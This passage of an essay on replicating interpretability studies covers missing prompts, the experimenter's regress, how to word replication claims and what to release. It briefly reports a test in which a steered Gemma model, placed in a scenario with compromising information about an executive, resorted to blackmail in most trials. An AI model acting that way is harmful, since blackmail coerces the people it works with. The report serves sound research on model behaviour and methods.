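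As in the invented example, failures in the sapphire experiment were weak evidence because errors could easily cause them. A vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways but can hardly gain it by accident, so mistakes usually lower the Q. One high reading therefore outweighed many low ones. A high interpretability score is weaker evidence than a high Q because, although a poor prompt often lowers the score, a test that reveals its answers raises it.

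Collins described a problem he called the *experimenter's regress*. Scientists can normally tell that an experiment worked because it gave the right sort of result. They can't do this when the right result is itself in dispute, because they need to know the correct outcome to decide which experiments were competent, and they need competent experiments to learn the correct outcome.

Collins developed the idea from a dispute in the 1970s over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Critics used electrical pulses of known strength to calibrate the detectors. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) argues that the calibration did not have to end the dispute, because Weber could have denied that such pulses resemble gravitational waves. Allan Franklin criticised the argument in a 1994 article on how to avoid the regress. In reply, Collins denied claiming that Weber's critics were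 irrational or that replication is impossible.

Judging a reconstructed prompt by whether it gives the paper's main result is circular in the same way. A replicator can instead calibrate the prompt on something nobody disputes, such as held-out labels or a made-up feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday". Collins's reply to the physicists applies here too, since the original team could say that a prompt might handle "Tuesday" well and still fail on subtle features. That objection is weaker if the calibration includes real features of varying difficulty. These checks never remove the circularity completely, but each one leaves critics with a narrower and less plausible objection.

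In *Replication after Collins* (June 2026), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues describe their observations of psychologists who carry out replications. They found that replicating a study makes researchers think about what should count as the same experiment and the same result. Researchers who have to write a replacement for a missing prompt must consider both questions too.

### When the missing prompt becomes an excuse

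When a reproduction fails, the original team can say that the replicator used the wrong prompt. They can say this about every failure, because every reconstruction differs from the original in some way. If this defence were always accepted, no failure could count against the paper, and a worse description of the method would make its findings safer from challenge.

Psychologists have had the same argument about context. Joseph Cesario has argued that failed replications are ambiguous while a finding is new, because a detail that seems incidental may be essential to the effect. Zwaan and colleagues agree that context matters but reject it as an automatic excuse for a failed replication. If defenders of the original theory can always cite some difference after the fact without testing it, the theory becomes unfalsifiable. They also treat the first study as flawless merely because it came first.

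They also object that if an effect depends on a delicate combination of conditions that even the original authors can't specify, it is hard to see how those authors predicted it. This objection is weaker for prompts, because interpretability researchers often revise a prompt many times until it gives good results, which would explain how they found such a combination. But a finding that appears only under a heavily tuned prompt may be a product of the tuning, and the original team would have to show that it isn't.

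Zwaan and colleagues propose that the original team replace the objection "your prompt was different", which can't be tested, with a specific prediction. For example, the team might say that its prompt included inactive passages and that the labels become too broad without them. The replicator can test this by running the pipeline with and without such passages. If the original result appears only with them, the team has defended its claim and shown that the method depends on inactive passages. If the result appears in neither case, their absence doesn't explain the failed replication.

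Whoever withheld the prompt is responsible for making that prediction, because they can usually settle the question by sending a text file, whereas an outsider could spend months on reconstructions and never know whether one was right. Running the original prompt is also more informative than any further reconstruction could be. In the invented example, belief stood at 43% after a failed run with a doubtful reconstruction. If the team then releases the prompt and the replicator runs it, belief rises to 87% after a success or falls to 8% after another failure, assuming the two runs are independent.

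This doesn't mean that readers should presume the original is false. The authors may have lost the prompt, or it may contain private data. If the data is private, they could run the replicator's frozen prompt and report whether it gives their original result. This would show whether the reconstruction was adequate without revealing anything confidential. If they can neither share the original prompt nor run this test, the only support for the finding is the evidence in the paper, and they can't cite the missing prompt as a reason to ignore evidence against the finding.

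The burden shifts to the original team only after the replicator has made a serious attempt, with a documented search, a frozen prompt and several failed alternatives. Even then, the burden covers only what that team left out. Hong, for instance, could reasonably ask Anthropic which layers it steered, but Hong was responsible for investigating the change of model and the errors in the code.

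## Wording the claim and releasing the evidence

Even a careful replication can mislead if readers learn only that the finding "replicated", because they can't tell from that whether the replicator had the original prompts. It is safer to state in one sentence which materials were original and which were new.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

The model sentences below cover four common situations, using invented numbers for the paper with an average detection score of 0.74.

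| What the replicator did | Model sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the original code | "We ran the released code with the original prompts, data and model version. The average score was 0.74, as in the paper." | The code version, a log of the run, and any changes needed to make the code work |
| Wrote new code but used the published prompts | "We wrote our own code and used the prompts in the paper's appendix. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.74 in the paper." | The prompts as the models received them, and a provenance table for everything else |
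| Wrote new code and reconstructed a prompt | "The explainer prompt is unpublished, so we wrote one from 20 published labels. Its labels matched 16 of 20 others in meaning. The average score was 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75 with five alternative prompts), compared with 0.74 in the paper." | A dated, frozen prompt, the check on held-out labels, and the sensitivity test |
| Tested the same idea with a new procedure | "We tested whether the features are interpretable by having people, not a language model, predict when each was active. This does not test the original scores." | An argument that the new procedure bears on the original claim |

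A replicator who reconstructs a prompt without checking it against published outputs should make a weaker claim, such as that the procedure is "based on the paper's description".

Even a rerun of the original code needs a sentence stating its outcome, because many reruns fail. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and came with code or data, only five had packages complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

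One study may need several of these sentences. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether facts decoded from language models' activations can also be decoded from *static word vectors*, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The researchers first repeated an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, predicting the locations of places and historical figures' years of death. They used the original list of names and the same split into training and test items. Their predictions explained 87% of the variance in location and 78% in year of death, compared with 88% and 79% in the original. They write that they "reproduce the published values" and print both sets of numbers, so readers can judge the match.

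The same researchers then ran what they call a conceptual replication of part of the emotion-concepts study by Sofroniew and colleagues. They averaged static word vectors over stories that another replicator had generated from the published prompt. This simple method picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. The result challenges one of the original study's inferences, that banning the emotion's name makes the vectors represent concepts and not just vocabulary. The researchers state that they tested the protocol, not Claude on the original stories, which Anthropic has not released. They add that their method can't address the steering results. Without these two caveats, a reader might think they had refuted the whole study.

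In a pipeline with several prompts, the claim for each result should reflect whichever step behind that result departs most from the original. If a replicator has the published scorer prompt but had to reconstruct the explainer prompt, the claim about the scores should say that a prompt was reconstructed, because the scores depend on both. A result calculated from the features without using labels doesn't need that statement.

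### Where the statement belongs

The title should not claim more than the study covers. Hollowell's title, for example, limits the claim to the geometry of emotion representations in a base open-weight model. If a reconstructed prompt affects the main result, the title has room for the words "with reconstructed prompts".

The abstract needs a full sentence about the reconstructed prompt, such as "The original explainer prompt is unpublished, so we used a reconstruction that we checked against published labels." Similarly, Hong mentions in the abstract that the original lacks some details and that the report documents the choices made in their place, then names most of them in the introduction.

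Hong also writes that every other choice matches the original wherever the original is specific. That isn't quite true of the neutral texts or the list of emotion words. It is hard to keep such a general claim accurate, so the replicator should check it against each row of the provenance table just before publication.

The methods section should include the provenance table, or at least the rows that affect the main result. The front page of the code repository should repeat the sentence from the abstract, because people who download the code may never open the paper.

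Putting a caveat only in an appendix misleads people who use the result without reading that far. Someone collecting replications for a review might assume that a failed replication used the original prompt and count it too heavily against the finding. Even peer reviewers may miss the caveat. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026), an interview study of researchers in human-computer interaction, nearly all participants said they put prompts in an appendix, and the interviews raised doubts about how much supplementary material reviewers read. The main text should therefore say that the replicator wrote the prompt, even if the prompt is long and its full text is in an appendix.

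### "Exact methodology" in the Gemma 4 replication

*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* is a replication of the emotion study from May 2026. It used Google's Gemma 4 31B, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. The introduction describes the replication as following Anthropic's "exact methodology", with the same emotions, prompt templates and analysis. The project's repository, *Gemotions* (2026), repeats the phrase and cites the original appendix as the source of the prompts. No prompts were missing, but the phrase still obscures several differences between the replication and the original study.

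| | Original study | Gemma 4 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 4 31B, compressed to 4 bits |
| Model that wrote the stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| Stories for each emotion and topic | 12 | 10 |
| Total stories | 205,200 | 171,000 |
| Neutral dialogues | Number not stated | 1,200 |

Computing each emotion vector from 1,000 stories instead of 1,200 probably matters little, because it increases the random error in the average by about 10% ($\sqrt{1200/1000} \approx 1.10$).

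Using a different model to write the stories could matter much more. The second main direction among the emotion vectors tracked arousal in Claude, but in Gemma it instead separated hostile states such as "vindictive" from tranquil ones such as "serene". The replicators suggest that this could reflect a real difference between the models or the "different prompt distributions" behind the stories. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with "same prompt templates", unless it refers to the texts that a different model wrote from those templates. It deserves to be taken seriously because van der Ben and colleagues found that results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. A reader who trusted the words "exact methodology" would have little reason to consider this explanation.

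The repository has a more useful table comparing the two studies' sizes, including the number of stories per emotion. But it leaves out the writer, and it lists about 1,200 neutral samples for Anthropic's study, which gives no such number. The figure may be a guess based on 12 dialogues for each of 100 topics, but the table doesn't mark it as one, so a later replicator could easily cite it as a fact about the original.

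An accurate version of the claim takes four sentences:

> We extracted emotion vectors from a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B, using the story and dialogue prompts in the original appendix. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote the texts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them in the original. We used 10 stories for each emotion and topic instead of 12. The original does not state the number of neutral dialogues, so we chose 1,200.

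This version is about as easy to read as the original claim, and it tells the reader where to look when a result differs.

Claims about results need the same care. The replicators also steered Gemma in a scenario in which an AI assistant discovers compromising information about an executive and can use it for blackmail. The model resorted to blackmail in 91% of trials when they subtracted the "calm" vector and in 82% when they added it, compared with 86% without steering. They conclude that the 9-point spread "demonstrates causal influence". With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of that difference is

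$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{100} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.048,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 18 points. All the steered conditions moved in the expected direction, which is mildly encouraging. "The rates changed as expected, but the differences could be due to chance" would be a fairer summary.

### Two papers that state their limits

Two papers from August 2026 withhold prompts and explain which results readers can still check. Neither is about interpretability, but an interpretability paper could borrow wording from both.

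Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, tested a chain of three AI agents meant to reduce false claims in a model's answers. Some of their 310 test prompts are about invented events involving real institutions, and some of the final answers present those events as real. They therefore keep the test prompts and answers out of the public release and share them with researchers on request. They release the agents' configurations, the code, the scores for every prompt and the labels from three human annotators.

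Anyone can use the public files to recompute the average scores, the agreement between annotators and every figure reported in the paper. Readers can also run the whole pipeline on their own prompts. They need the withheld text to rerun an AI judge on the answers or to have new people label them.

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) studied how a three-stage pipeline handles incomplete or conflicting evidence about consumer complaints. The public files exclude the prompts and the model's raw responses. Rahman lists what readers can verify, including the counts, tables and confidence intervals, and states that the files do not allow an exact replay of the prompts and responses.

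Rahman states the omission just as clearly, but it is more serious because Rahman withheld the prompts altogether, whereas Gosmar and Dahl withheld the test questions but published the agents' instructions. A stage in Rahman's pipeline counts as successful only if the model's output includes a positive judgement of validity. Depending on the stage, 42 to 52% of outputs met this standard with clean evidence, and none did at any stage with degraded evidence. Readers can confirm the zeros from the released data but can't tell whether the prompt's wording made them almost inevitable, for example by telling the model to reject incomplete evidence. They could have checked this if Rahman had published the prompt template with the case details left blank.

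Stating which evidence a paper has released helps a replicator decide what to attempt. When a paper releases its scores but not its prompts, anyone can recheck the arithmetic done on the scores, and a replicator needs to reconstruct only the steps that produced them.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Interpretability has no established standard for reporting prompts, so the closest guidance comes from software engineering and human-computer interaction. That guidance is for people reporting their own studies, but most of it applies equally to replicators.

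Korn and colleagues based their guideline on a survey of reviewers for the conferences whose papers they had examined. They contacted 612 people, received 105 responses and analysed 89. Of those, 69% considered the exact prompts essential, 82% the exact model version and 61% a discussion of prompts as a threat to validity. The guideline therefore requires all three. It only recommends that authors report how they refined their prompts and how other versions performed. People who care about prompts were probably more likely to respond, so reviewers in general may be less demanding.

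Baltes and colleagues go further. Their guidelines, first released in August 2025 and revised through June 2026, require authors to publish every prompt in the supplementary material and representative examples in the paper itself. Authors must also explain how they chose any worked examples and, if a program assembles the prompts, document its rules. Baltes and colleagues also suggest keeping a changelog of each prompt revision and the reason for it.

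When full disclosure is impossible, the advice depends on the obstacle. If a confidentiality agreement prevents publication, authors should provide summaries and representative examples. If they can share part of a prompt, they must remove personal details, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark what they changed. If a commercial tool's system prompt is secret, they must report everything they can see and acknowledge the rest as a limitation. They should also record the tool's version and the date of use, since hidden prompts can change between releases.

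Baltes and colleagues add three principles for reviewers. Evaluating a secret system can be valid science, but the contribution is weaker the less of the system others can inspect. Scientific instruments must be fully disclosed even when the object of study can't be. In interpretability research on Claude, the weights are part of the object of study, so Anthropic can keep them private without making a paper worthless. The prompts for an explainer and a scorer are measuring instruments, so under the third principle a summary of them is not enough. This is stricter than the group's own exception for confidential prompts, and the guidelines don't specify which applies when an instrument is itself confidential.

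*Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* recommends more selective disclosure. Its participants often built systems with dozens of prompts and thought that printing all of them would obscure the paper's contribution. They favoured reporting a prompt if it was critical to the paper's claims, hard to develop or useful to others. For example, a paper wouldn't need to include the exact prompt behind a button that summarises text. In interpretability work, stimulus, explainer and scorer prompts are usually critical to the claims, so authors following either approach would publish them.

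### What the replicator should release

A replicator who complains about a missing prompt should leave no such gaps for the next person. A complete release includes:

- The prompts exactly as the models received them, including system prompts, worked examples and spacing, together with the templates and the code that fills them in.

- Every rejected candidate, with its date, the reason for rejecting it and any results it produced. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the final prompt was the first attempt or the twentieth.

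- The exact version of each model, the dates of use and all decoding settings. Gosmar and Dahl attach a fingerprint of the model's weights, the random seed and the context length to each score from their AI judges, so that others can confirm they are running the same configuration.

- All raw outputs, including failures. On 27 of Gosmar and Dahl's 310 prompts, the model that scored the answers returned the wrong fields, and fixed substitute values entered the data. Readers can identify those rows only because the scores for each prompt are public. Rahman likewise accounts for all 720 planned calls, including seven that errors such as timeouts left without a usable record.

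- A dated list of deviations from the plan and corrections to earlier versions.

- A record of contact with the original authors, giving the date, the questions and whether they replied. The replicator should ask permission before quoting private messages and can otherwise summarise them.

Raw outputs are worth releasing even when the prompts are public. As Baltes and colleagues point out, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, and its provider may later change or withdraw it. The saved outputs may then be the only way to check the scores.

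Gosmar and Dahl also keep a good record of corrections. They explain that some figures in earlier versions of their paper came from a different run and can't be reproduced from the released data. They also describe a change they decided against. Their annotators judged that 10.8% of the answers to the questions about invented events presented the events as real, but agreement between the annotators was below the usual standard. Revising one labelling rule would have improved agreement and cut the figure to 6.5%. They kept the original rule because they thought of the revision only after seeing where the annotators disagreed. A replicator who discovers a better prompt after the final run could likewise describe it and leave the main result unchanged.

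Reconstructed prompts need a clear label in the file itself, such as "written by the replicators; original unpublished". People copy prompts from repositories without reading the documentation, so a reconstruction can soon be mistaken for the original, as could the guess about 1,200 neutral samples.

### Whether qualification discourages replication

Replications already bring little prestige, and a replicator may fear that admitting to guesswork will give reviewers a reason to reject the paper. The interviews in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* suggest that such fears affect what people report, although participants were discussing their own systems, not replications. Some were reluctant to tell even the interviewers how they had developed their prompts, because the process was unsystematic and describing it might damage their credibility. One recalled that a small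 change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, but the paper never mentioned it. Reviewers' demands can also be expensive to meet, and one participant had to run a technical comparison costing around \$20,000 to get a paper accepted.

Too many caveats can also hide the ones that matter. Rahman repeats in several sections that the study doesn't establish whether the complaints were true or whether any company broke the law, though few readers would expect an experiment on a language model to establish either. The much more important fact that the prompts are unavailable appears in the methods section.

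The best reply to these concerns is that the qualification takes only one sentence in the abstract and one table in the methods section, and a replicator who kept the table from the start has already done most of the work. Checks such as the sensitivity test do take time and money, but a replicator who can't run them can still publish a smaller claim, because a run with an unchecked reconstruction is worth reporting if it is described accurately.

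That reply addresses the effort but not the fear of rejection. If reviewers criticise a replicator who admits to reconstructing a prompt but accept one who writes "exact methodology", replicators have an incentive to be vague. Reviewers can reduce that incentive by asking every author the same questions, which Korn and colleagues suggest adding to review forms. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to request only minor revisions for missing prompt details in most cases, and not to demand a justification for every word. If reviewers followed this advice, replicators would risk little by admitting that they had reconstructed a prompt.
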